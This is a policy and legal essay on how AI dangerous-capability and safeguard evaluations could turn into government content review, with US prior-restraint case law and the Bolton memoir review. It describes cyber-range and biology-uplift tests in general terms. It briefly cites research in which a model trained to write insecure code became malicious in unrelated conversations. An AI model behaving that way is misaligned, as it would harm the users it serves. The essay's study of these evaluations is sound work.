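# Keeping AI dangerous-capability evaluations from becoming content review

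## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and how it could become content review

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, usually by breaking into computer systems or making a biological or chemical weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Government bodies also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing center, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until it became CAISSI in 2026. They focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, and sometimes test them before public release.

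The same models answer questions about elections, abortion and war. An office that sees a model early and has a say over its release could shape those answers too. That would be content review, meaning official examination of expression in which approval, access or penalty depends on the message. People most fear the form called viewpoint control, which is the use of official power to favor or suppress an opinion or a side in a dispute. How easily a test of hacking skill could become either depends a good deal on how the test works.

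### How an evaluation runs

The evaluators start with a set of tasks. They give the model tools that a human would use, such as a command line, and a simple program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. They fix a budget, let the model work, and score the attempt automatically or with experts. Then they compare the score with a threshold, if they have one, and write a report.

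AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a good example of a dangerous-capability evaluation. It simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that within weeks a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

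The test is scored by whether the model has taken over the network, so nobody has to read the model's prose. Judgment enters in the design, through choices that aren't political but all affect the result. The range has no active defenders, and the model pays no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on the range, but only 2.5 million on its suite of shorter tasks. For that suite, it reports the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Without the lower cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the figure. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on estimates of the human time for the rest.

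Thresholds are even less precise. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon. The company also judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns help to experts and novel weapons. Test scores inform such decisions, but somebody still has to judge when a model can "plausibly help".

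Biology evaluations also face the difficulty that a language model can't do laboratory work itself. Some evaluators therefore measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the tools and information already available. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned each person either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers off. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors who did not know which group a person belonged to judged the results. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group,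 a difference well within chance. The AI group did get further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI reduced success) to 2.62.

This reassuring result may be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Of the 77 people in the AI group, only 29 went into their last attempt with the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Poor lab technique therefore explains only some of the failures. The models often gave wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The effect of AI is already large on tasks that require no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift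 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of computer-based problems, with 10 participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with scientific training and some programming. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this figure with the weak laboratory result.

Uplift also depends on the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, another company's model, by scoring novices' written plans against 14 indicators. Reflection says the trial was too small for statistical significance. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to measure how much danger its release would add. But a model could help novices much more than a search engine does and no more than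 a competitor's model. The same model could therefore fail against one baseline and pass against the other, which gives whoever picks the baseline a lot of influence over the verdict.

### Capability, safeguards and content

All the tests above are *capability evaluations*, which measure what a model can do by its success at a task. A *safeguard evaluation* tests what a model refuses to help with, and the score reflects how often and in how much detail the model complies with dangerous requests. A *content evaluation* tests what a model says on a subject, and evaluators score it by comparing the model's answers with those they regard as correct or acceptable.

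To measure capability accurately, evaluators have to test it separately from safeguards, because a model may refuse a task it can do. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the capabilities of US comparison models with the developers' system-level safeguards off, then ran its safeguard tests with them on. The safeguard tests included a set of biology questions that "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy".

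Safeguard evaluation is the kind that could most easily become content review, because it scores refusals and the people who run it are already judging what a model says. The BioTIER benchmark is a careful example. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts about biology. They marked 398 as questions that a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks, and 144 as questions that it should answer, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus. Marshall and colleagues would still let verified researchers get answers to some of the questions marked for refusal. Even after all this review, they describe the threshold of risk as "currently a gradient, not a solid line", and they had to choose where on that gradient a model should start refusing.

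Such a benchmark consists of a list of prompts, a ruling on whether a good model answers each one, and a score. If someone replaced the virology questions with questions about vaccine mandates or border policy, the same software could still grade the answers and chart the results. Nobody can do this to The Last Ones, because it tests whether a model can break into a network, which has nothing to do with the model's opinion on immigration.

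Marshall and colleagues point to general-purpose safety benchmarks that already mix the two, such as HarmBench, DoNotAnswer and SORRY-Bench, which test refusals of hate speech and harassment alongside cybercrime and weapons. Another, TrustLLM, covers truthfulness and fairness. A company may have good reasons to want all of this from its chatbot. But if a government required models to pass the same tests before release, it would be grouping requests for a working exploit with speech that the US Constitution mostly protects.

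Refusing to explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen does not seem to suppress any viewpoint, because there is no side to take. This is the main reason safeguard evaluation is defensible. Governments can also hardly do without it, because a model that can write exploits but reliably refuses to do so for strangers poses a different risk from one that helps anybody. But the argument holds only while each prompt asks for something that would give real uplift toward a serious harm, and the method includes no check that the prompts still do.

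### Who holds the fear

In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a review of AI models before release. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that the conditions for approval could change over time. Today's condition might be proof that a model has guardrails against helping users build a cyber weapon. Under later administrations it could become proof that the model produces no outputs "we consider harmful", and then a demand to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". The first condition already concerns guardrails, so each later step changes the list of things a model must not say.

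Loesel's evidence is China, where a registration scheme for algorithms grew into an approval process that depends on political content. One example from a country where the ruling party controls the courts can't support the claim that an American checkpoint "will inevitably" develop the same way. Loesel accepts testing and recommends that companies keep sharing models with CAISI voluntarily, but objects to making them get an official's permission.

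The Center for American Progress, on the left, has a similar worry about the Trump administration. In its August 2026 article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner finds it "easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding unconstitutional content directives" as a condition of release. Conner cites no case of such a demand, but infers the risk from the administration's record, including its order against "woke AI" and its fight with Anthropic, and from its refusal to publish the framework it uses to review new models. In Conner's other example, officials could favor one party without changing what a model says, by naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early use of a new model before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

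Others have joined in, and they don't sort neatly by party. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) holds that once release needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product that people can use to create expressive content. The White House itself, in a post that PBS quoted in June 2026, called oversight of all new models an overreach that "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". And in a January 2026 poll by FIRE, a free-speech organization, 72% of Americans were concerned that officials could use AI regulation to criminalize criticism of themselves. (The poll asked about regulation in general,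 and most respondents have probably never heard of a capability evaluation.)

The fear that dangerous-capability evaluations will become content review is widespread, but for the United States it is mostly a prediction. It is easier to examine if we ask how the change would happen.

### Routes of expansion

An evaluation can most easily become content review through a vague category of harm. "Cyberattack" has a roughly defined scope, but "harmful output", the middle step in Loesel's sequence, has no defined limits, so an official can broaden it without amending any rule. Evaluations can also become content review under voluntary standards. In comments on a bill that combines such standards with private auditors, the Cato Institute warns that procurement rules and liability can make them mandatory in practice, and that developers would then narrow "the range of lawful speech deemed safe".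 It proposes requiring standards to be content-neutral, apart from a short list of catastrophic harms.

An institute can also add a test of content to an existing capability-evaluation program. Once it has engineers, computing power, access agreements and a report template, adding a few hundred prompts takes few extra resources, and the new chapter gains authority from appearing beside the old ones. One of the US center's reports on Chinese models, for example, scored political narratives alongside hacking skill.

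People the evaluators did not have in mind can also reuse the findings, without any change to the test. AISI published its result on Mythos Preview with a warning that the range was easier than a real target. An official who wants to block a release can quote the 3 successes in 10 and omit the warning. A safeguard evaluation is riskier in this respect because it leaves a record of how a model answered many sensitive questions, which someone with different interests could later search.

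The last route bypasses the evaluation. An official who can withhold approval without giving reasons doesn't need a content criterion, because the company will guess what the official wants. In the summer of 2026, the government restricted two Anthropic models and then let them return. Londoño complained that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. The critics say this was licensing in disguise. Whether or not they are right, a company in that position has reason to avoid annoying the officials who decide, and one obvious way is to adjust its model's political answers. Outsiders couldn't find the demand in a document, because nobody would have to write it down. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* (2026) which models the unpublished framework covers.

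### Criteria, findings and decision rights

Each of these routes runs through one of three places where a legislature, a court or the evaluators themselves can set a limit.

*Criteria* set what an evaluation may test and the threshold at which a result counts as dangerous. They fail when categories are vague or when more tests are added. Cato tries to limit them with a short list of catastrophic harms.

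Rules on *findings* govern what an evaluation may report, in what form and to whom. Such a rule might require evaluators to include the caveats with any score they share outside their agency, or to withhold full transcripts from other agencies. Secrecy can keep exploits from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the findings.

*Decision rights* determine who may act on a finding, with what powers, for how long and subject to whose review. Most of the critics' proposals concern these rights. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override when that happens. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. *A First Amendment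 Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any scheme to license model weights (a model's learned numbers) should carry free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether the weights count as speech.

Limiting a reviewer's criteria, findings or decision rights does little to limit the other two. Narrow criteria won't protect a company from an official who may say no without citing them, and a right of appeal is little use if the rule under appeal forbids anything "harmful". The same questions therefore apply to each of the ten cases that follow, from film censorship to current bills in Congress: what limited the reviewer's criteria, findings and decision rights, and did those limits hold when someone had a reason to exceed them?

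## Film licensing and Freedman v. Maryland: what US courts require of prior review

American courts treat stopping speech in advance as worse than punishing it afterwards. A *prior restraint* is an official ban or permission requirement that applies before publication. Hostility to such restraints is older than the United States. England's Printing Act of 1662 required printers to submit every work to an official with broad power to suppress whatever seemed "heretical, seditious, schismatical, or offensive". Justice Antonin Scalia described this licensing system in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) as the core abuse that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech was directed against.

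The classic prior restraint is an order against a particular publication, and the government very rarely gets one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US law could restrict dangerous AI, takes its test for such orders from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The government must show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. It failed to show this in that case, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from printing a classified Defense Department study. In 1979 it did win an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but only in a district court, and it dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject.

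Under a licensing scheme, nobody may publish without permission, so officials don't need to ban particular works. Pre-release approval of AI models would be such a scheme. The leading case on what a licensing scheme must contain is Freedman v. Maryland, which concerned a movie theater in Baltimore.

### The Maryland film board

Maryland made it a crime to show a film that its State Board of Censors had not licensed. The board had to approve films that were "moral and proper" and reject any that were obscene or that, in its judgment, tended to corrupt morals or incite people to crime. Films that presented contempt for the law as respectable counted as inciting crime. An exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the board. The state convicted him even though it admitted that the film broke none of the board's standards and would have received a license.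 According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*, his case took two years to reach the Supreme Court.

Freedman challenged Maryland's review procedure. He didn't argue that states may never review films in advance, because the Court had recently rejected that argument in a case from Chicago. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the board had no deadline for reviewing a film. If it rejected one, the exhibitor could ask board members to look again, then appeal to a city court and finally to the state's highest court. The exhibitor could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported case that shows how long an appeal took, the first court ruling took four months and final vindication took six.

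That film's exhibitor won, as did every other exhibitor whose appeal to the highest court appears in the reports. The board had plainly been rejecting films it had no right to reject, but few people had a reason to challenge its decisions. One film was rarely worth a lawsuit to a theater owner, and a distributor could show it without trouble in most of the country, since only four states and a handful of cities still had active censorship laws.

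The Court reversed Freedman's conviction. States could keep requiring exhibitors to submit films, Justice William Brennan wrote, but only with safeguards that Maryland lacked.

The censor must carry the burden of proof. In Maryland the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge that the film deserved protection, so a film could go unshown only because nobody could afford to defend it.

The censor must also, within a short period fixed in advance, either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision. These rules prevent a board from banning a film by delaying its decision, and from having the final say in practice. Brennan thought a board should not have that power because "the censor's business is to censor", which makes a board less sensitive to free expression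 than a judge.

The last requirement is a prompt final decision from the courts. Even a mistaken refusal deters exhibitors while it stands, and a film that wins after a long delay may have missed the best time for its release. As a model, Brennan pointed to New York's procedure against obscene books, which provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their positions and a ruling within two days of the hearing.

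These safeguards all concern who has the right to decide. The Court expressly declined to rule on Freedman's other complaint, that the board's criteria were too vague. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black would have abolished film censorship, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be".

### A mayor's discretion over newspaper racks

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed licensing criteria in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a dispute over newspaper racks on sidewalks. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for racks on public property. The mayor had to state reasons for a refusal and could attach any conditions "deemed necessary and reasonable by the Mayor". The publisher of the *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit and won by four votes to three.

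Brennan, again writing for the majority, saw two dangers. First, a newspaper that depends on street sales has a reason to endorse the mayor in the next election, or at least to stop its criticism, even if nobody at city hall asks it to. Second, if the mayor punishes a hostile paper, the paper will struggle to prove it, because without written standards the mayor can give almost any explanation. The duty to give reasons did not help, because the mayor could just write that a permit was "not in the public interest".

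The city asked the Court to assume that the mayor would consider only health, safety and welfare, but Brennan refused. Limits on an official's discretion have to be explicit in the law itself, in a binding interpretation of it, or in well-established practice. A quick appeal can't make up for missing standards, because the judge would have nothing to measure the decision against.

This is probably the best legal answer to the worry that an AI company will adjust its model's politics to please officials who have demanded nothing. But *Lakewood* doesn't apply to every permit. Brennan's counterexample was the building permit, which a city could occasionally use against an unpopular newspaper but which is a poor tool for censorship. The newsrack permits were more dangerous because they applied specifically to the circulation of newspapers and because publishers had to renew them every year, which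 let the mayor judge next year's paper by last year's. A developer of frontier models is in a similar position if it has to submit each new model to the same office, where officials already know how the previous one answers questions about them.

The dissenters thought that if a city could ban newsracks entirely, it could license them as it liked. Brennan replied with two cases about loudspeaker trucks. In 1948 the Court struck down a rule that let a police chief decide who could use them, and seven months later it let a city ban them completely. Unlike a total ban, a discretionary permit lets an official choose between speakers. If the same reasoning covers AI, a government that could keep a whole class of models off the market still could not let an official pick the exceptions.

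### Why a park permit needs less

Chicago required a permit for any event of more than 50 people in a public park. The Park District could refuse one on 13 grounds, such as an incomplete form, unpaid damage from an earlier event, a conflicting booking, or an unreasonable danger to health or safety. It had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal in writing. Organizers of rallies for legalizing marijuana, who had received some permits but not others, argued that the District, like film censors under *Freedman*, should have to go to court each time it refused.

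The Court unanimously disagreed in *Thomas*. None of the 13 grounds concerned what a speaker might say, and picnickers and soccer players needed the same permit. Such a scheme is *content-neutral*. It still needs adequate standards and effective court review, but officials may deny a permit and leave the applicant to sue, and the ordinance doesn't have to set a deadline for the judge to rule.

The organizers also objected that the District "may" refuse a permit on these grounds but isn't required to, so it could waive the rules for groups it liked. Scalia replied that courts could deal with favoritism if a pattern of it appeared. That is reasonable for a park with many applicants, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a pattern of favoritism among them could take years to show.

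If a court regards an AI licensing test as content-neutral, the reviewing office can refuse a release on clear published grounds and wait for the developer to sue. Otherwise, *Freedman* applies, and the office must quickly approve the model or go to court and prove its case.

### Whether a model or its output is speech

These rules matter only if releasing a model involves expression. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software is speech or whether the output of a language model is.

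Mark and Scher consider training algorithms and model weights separately. Training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them with each other, as cryptographers did with the encryption code at issue in lawsuits of the 1990s. Model weights probably aren't, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and they instruct a machine rather than convey ideas to a person. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers, although the First Amendment doesn't protect the elevator shafts. They also raise the obvious objection that a language model's whole function, unlike a skyscraper's, is to produce language.

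In *Lakewood*, it was enough that newspapers reach readers through newsracks; the publisher did not have to show that the metal boxes were speech. A developer could make the same argument about weights, since people can't get a model's answers without them. The comparison is imperfect because a newsrack holds articles already written, while weights hold no finished text. But it suggests that a court could apply free-speech rules to licensing weights without deciding that the weights themselves are speech, which is close to the protection Vagle recommends.

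The case for protecting output is stronger. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a person who uses a model as a tool to express something, much as the Supreme Court has protected corporations that spend money on political messages. They don't think the model has speech rights of its own, since it doesn't consist of people as a corporation does. The best opposing argument, which they cite from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, is that the Court has protected speech by foreign propagandists and dead people because living Americans benefit from hearing it. Mark and Scher answer that having a listener doesn't make something speech, just as a falling tree doesn't speak because someone hears it.

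A federal judge in Florida faced this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her son, a heavy user of the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let the case go ahead and declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive the output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court decided the point. A trial judge's preliminary view binds no other court, and the suit sought compensation for harm, which raises different problems from a license. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give models a high level of protection, and this seems the safer assumption.

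### Could a licensing law for AI survive?

Even on that assumption, Mark and Scher argue that "a licensing regime that includes content-neutral safety tests could be acceptable", because safety tests in Western countries target dangerous conduct, not opinions.

This is fairly convincing for capability evaluations. If an office refused to approve a model because it had taken over a simulated corporate network, its reason would resemble the unreasonable danger for which the Park District could deny a permit. But Chicago's rule covered picnickers as well as protesters, while an AI licensing law would single out products that mostly produce text. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the same threshold to any software that can attack a network by itself. Courts have also allowed restrictions on software for what it does. Mark and Scher cite a case in which a court let a prosecution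 for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software proceed, and restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable "ghost guns". The judges in such cases disagreed about whether software is speech, but agreed that the government had a good enough reason to regulate what the software does.

The argument is weaker for safeguard evaluations, as Mark and Scher partly concede. They see "a legitimate chance" that a court would call mandatory tests content-based, and they expect protection against biological weapons to require filtering text by its content. In constitutional law, a rule is content-based if it singles out a topic, even when it takes no side. Their example is a ban on cannabis imagery in public service announcements. A benchmark that marks certain virology questions for refusal also singles out a topic, so it isn't content-neutral even if it suppresses no viewpoint.

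The label also affects how strong the government's reasons must be. A content-neutral rule must be substantially related to an important government interest, and courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important enough. A content-based rule must pass *strict scrutiny*, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Governments rarely meet this standard. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think this precedent would cover AI help with biological weapons, but that some judges might find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

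The comparison with *Holder* is loose. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two particular groups on the government's list, whereas a developer releases a model to millions of people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with terrorism. To show narrow tailoring, the government would probably need evidence that the answers it wants models to withhold give real uplift. The developer's lawyers would cite the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than novices with only the internet.

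Mark and Scher also make the procedure sound easier than it is. They write that a content-neutral scheme doesn't need procedural safeguards. *Thomas* exempts such a scheme from *Freedman*'s procedural requirements, but still requires adequate standards and effective judicial review. Mark and Scher take for granted that an approval law would contain clear standards, but such standards would be hard to write. Whether a model could "plausibly help" someone with a basic technical background is a much less objective question than whether a group seeking a park permit has paid for past damage to a lawn.

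Mark and Scher raise another objection themselves, that a mandatory test might change a model's speech by accident. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They also cite evidence that safety training can worsen political bias. A company that retrained its model to pass a biology test could therefore change the model's answers about politics, although no official had asked for that. Mark and Scher reply that the test's purpose is to prevent catastrophic misuse and that better understanding of models could reduce the side effects. The first point helps more in court than the second, which depends on unfinished research.

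Their claim therefore holds for a narrow law that lets officials refuse a release only on published capability thresholds, by a deadline, and subject to appeal in court. A law that also covers refusals should include *Freedman*'s safeguards from the start, in case a court requires them. However, officials might then have to prove to a judge within weeks that a model has a capability whose details they want to keep secret. Mark and Scher note that the government already avoids some trials over leaks because the evidence would reveal more secrets.

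### Pressure without a license

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) that officials can impose an unconstitutional prior restraint even if they have no power to license. Rhode Island had a commission whose job was to "educate the public" about indecent books and recommend prosecutions. It sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered objectionable for people under 18, asked for their "cooperation" and told them that the local police had the lists too. Sales of the listed books stopped, although the state later admitted that several weren't legally obscene. The Court called this "informal censorship". The commission had created a system of prior restraint with no notice, hearing or judicial review, whereas a prosecutor would have had to win a trial.

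Officials may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it to suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 2024 to Maria Vullo, formerly New York's chief insurance regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Vullo had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. An appeals court had found only permissible government speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It treated several factors as useful guides: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. By this standard, even a polite request to an AI company can be coercive if it comes from an official who controls the company's export permissions or federal contracts. The government's 2026 request that OpenAI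 limit a launch would raise the same question.

The NRA gained little from its victory. The justices assumed that its allegations were true, and the NRA still had to prove them, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out. It never got the chance to do so against Vullo, because in July 2025 the appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The court's reason was the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against a third party and restricting the NRA's speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

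People whom government pressure affects only indirectly have even less chance of challenging it in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued dozens of federal officials who had urged platforms to act against misinformation about COVID-19 and elections. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had *standing*, the personal stake needed to sue. They had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's posts on it. But the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started doing so before most of their contacts with the officials. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best evidence, but the pressure had largely subsided by the time she sued in 2022, and she couldn't show that it was likely to affect her again.

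The plaintiffs in *Murthy* also said that they were now censoring themselves. The danger of self-censorship had been enough to let the publisher sue in *Lakewood*, where the permit law applied to it directly, but it was not enough for the *Murthy* users, who only feared what a platform might do. An AI developer under pressure would be in roughly the position of the Rhode Island distributors, who might have sued but found it easier to stop selling the books. If the developer gave in, its users would have to prove which official had demanded which change to the model's answers, and that the company would not have made the change anyway. Most such suits would probably fail, because companies retrain their models often and for many reasons.

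## Classification rules and the review of John Bolton's book

Americans who work with government secrets sign agreements to protect them, and many of these agreements let officials review the signer's writing before publication. Courts accept this. Reviewers are supposed to look only for classified information, which detailed rules define. The system is therefore a good test of whether narrow written criteria can restrain a reviewer who has other reasons to stop a text. The White House had such reasons in 2020 because John Bolton, a former national security adviser, was about to publish an unflattering memoir of his time with President Trump.

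### The limits in Executive Order 13526

Most US classification rests on executive orders. President Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees the system, issued new appeal procedures under it.

The text on the Obama White House website sets four conditions for classifying information. The official who classifies it must have the authority to do so. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall under one of the listed subjects. The official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage.

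The list has eight entries:

- military plans, weapons systems and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programs for safeguarding nuclear materials and facilities
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security
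- weapons of mass destruction

Officials can't add to this list, so they can't, for example, classify information just because it might reduce public confidence. But some entries are broad. "Foreign relations" covers most of a national security adviser's work, and the last two entries would cover nearly everything that a dangerous-capability evaluation measures.

If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials must leave it unclassified. If they doubt which of the three levels applies (confidential, secret or top secret), they must choose the lower one. President Clinton's 1995 order contained the first rule, President George W. Bush dropped it in 2003, and Obama restored it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. A president can remove any limit in the order just as easily. An outsider can't enforce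 the rule in court either, because *Executive Order 13526* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, doesn't create any "rights subject to judicial review".

Classification also has time limits. The official who classifies something sets a date or event for its release. If the official can't set an earlier date, the limit is normally 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Most historically valuable records lose their classification automatically at 25 years, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

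The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. This is the closest the order comes to banning viewpoint control. It is hard to enforce because one passage can both embarrass a president and damage national security, and an official who cares only about the embarrassment can still describe the damage truthfully.

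A separate rule bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security. It would protect a paper on why neural networks learn, but probably not one on getting a model to break into power stations.

People who lawfully hold classified information can challenge its status within their agency, and the order forbids retaliation against them. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a document for release. Both groups can appeal to a panel of experts and senior officials from several agencies, and only the president can overturn its declassification decisions. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that over 1,200 appeals were waiting, more than half because an agency had missed a deadline. An AI company with a release planned for next month couldn't wait for such a panel, though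 historians may be able to.

### Weapons data that nobody has to classify

Under the executive order, information becomes secret only when an official decides to make it secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, instead treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of their nuclear fuel, as "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates them until the government releases them. Lawyers call such information *born secret*.

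Mark and Scher emphasize that the data need not come from the government. The rule also applies to private companies and university researchers. Read literally, it would make a bomb design secret even if a physicist had worked it out at home and no official had ever seen it. Unlike the order, the Act does not require government ownership, and nobody has to identify any damage before the restriction begins. The Act's main limit is its subject matter, which is narrow and fairly easy to recognize.

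The government tested how far the rule reaches in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, wrote the magazine's article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the Act covered the information wherever he had found it. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would injure free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months, until the newspaper letter made it pointless.

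According to Mark and Scher, no other court has directly addressed the born-secret rule, so its constitutional status remains uncertain. The case also shows that ideas are hard to keep secret in practice, because an injunction against one magazine couldn't stop other people from reaching the same conclusions. Mark and Scher expect AI secrets to be harder to keep than nuclear ones because AI development has lower physical barriers.

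### Two reviews of one manuscript

Bolton was Trump's national security adviser from April 2018 to September 2019. He had signed three nondisclosure agreements, two of which covered especially sensitive intelligence. Those two required him to submit for review any writing that might contain such intelligence, and to wait for written permission before showing it to anyone without the right clearance. On December 30, 2019, he sent a manuscript of more than 500 pages to the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and security staff.

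Ellen Knight, a career official on loan from the National Archives, reviewed the book. Her staff completed more than 135 such reviews during her time at the NSC. Her lawyer, Kenneth Wainstein (2020), described the review in a letter to both sides in the government's lawsuit against Bolton. Knight and a colleague found classification problems in hundreds of passages, and each read the whole manuscript four times. In four meetings lasting 14 hours in total, Knight and Bolton worked out what he should cut, disguise or attribute to a public source. An experienced official who had not worked on the book then read it and found nothing classified. On April 27, 2020, Knight told Bolton that she had no more changes, and the next day she told the NSC's lawyers that she was ready to clear the book.

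Bolton asked Knight about his clearance letter roughly six times in nine days, and on the lawyers' instructions she replied that the process was "ongoing". The lawyers had told her to wait, saying that the pandemic was keeping them busy. In fact, Bolton's successor, Robert O'Brien, had read the manuscript, concluded that Knight was wrong, and ordered a second review.

O'Brien gave the job to Michael Ellis, a political appointee who had been an NSC lawyer until that March. According to Wainstein, Ellis had never held classification authority before. Between May 2 and June 9 he marked hundreds of passages as classified. On June 10 he took the training that officials need before they may classify information. The government said he then looked over his work again and saw no reason to change it. Knight learned of the second review that evening, from Justice Department lawyers who were preparing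 to sue.

By then the NSC's chief lawyer had told Bolton's side in writing that the manuscript still contained classified information. Bolton had already sent the final text to the printer without getting permission or telling the government.

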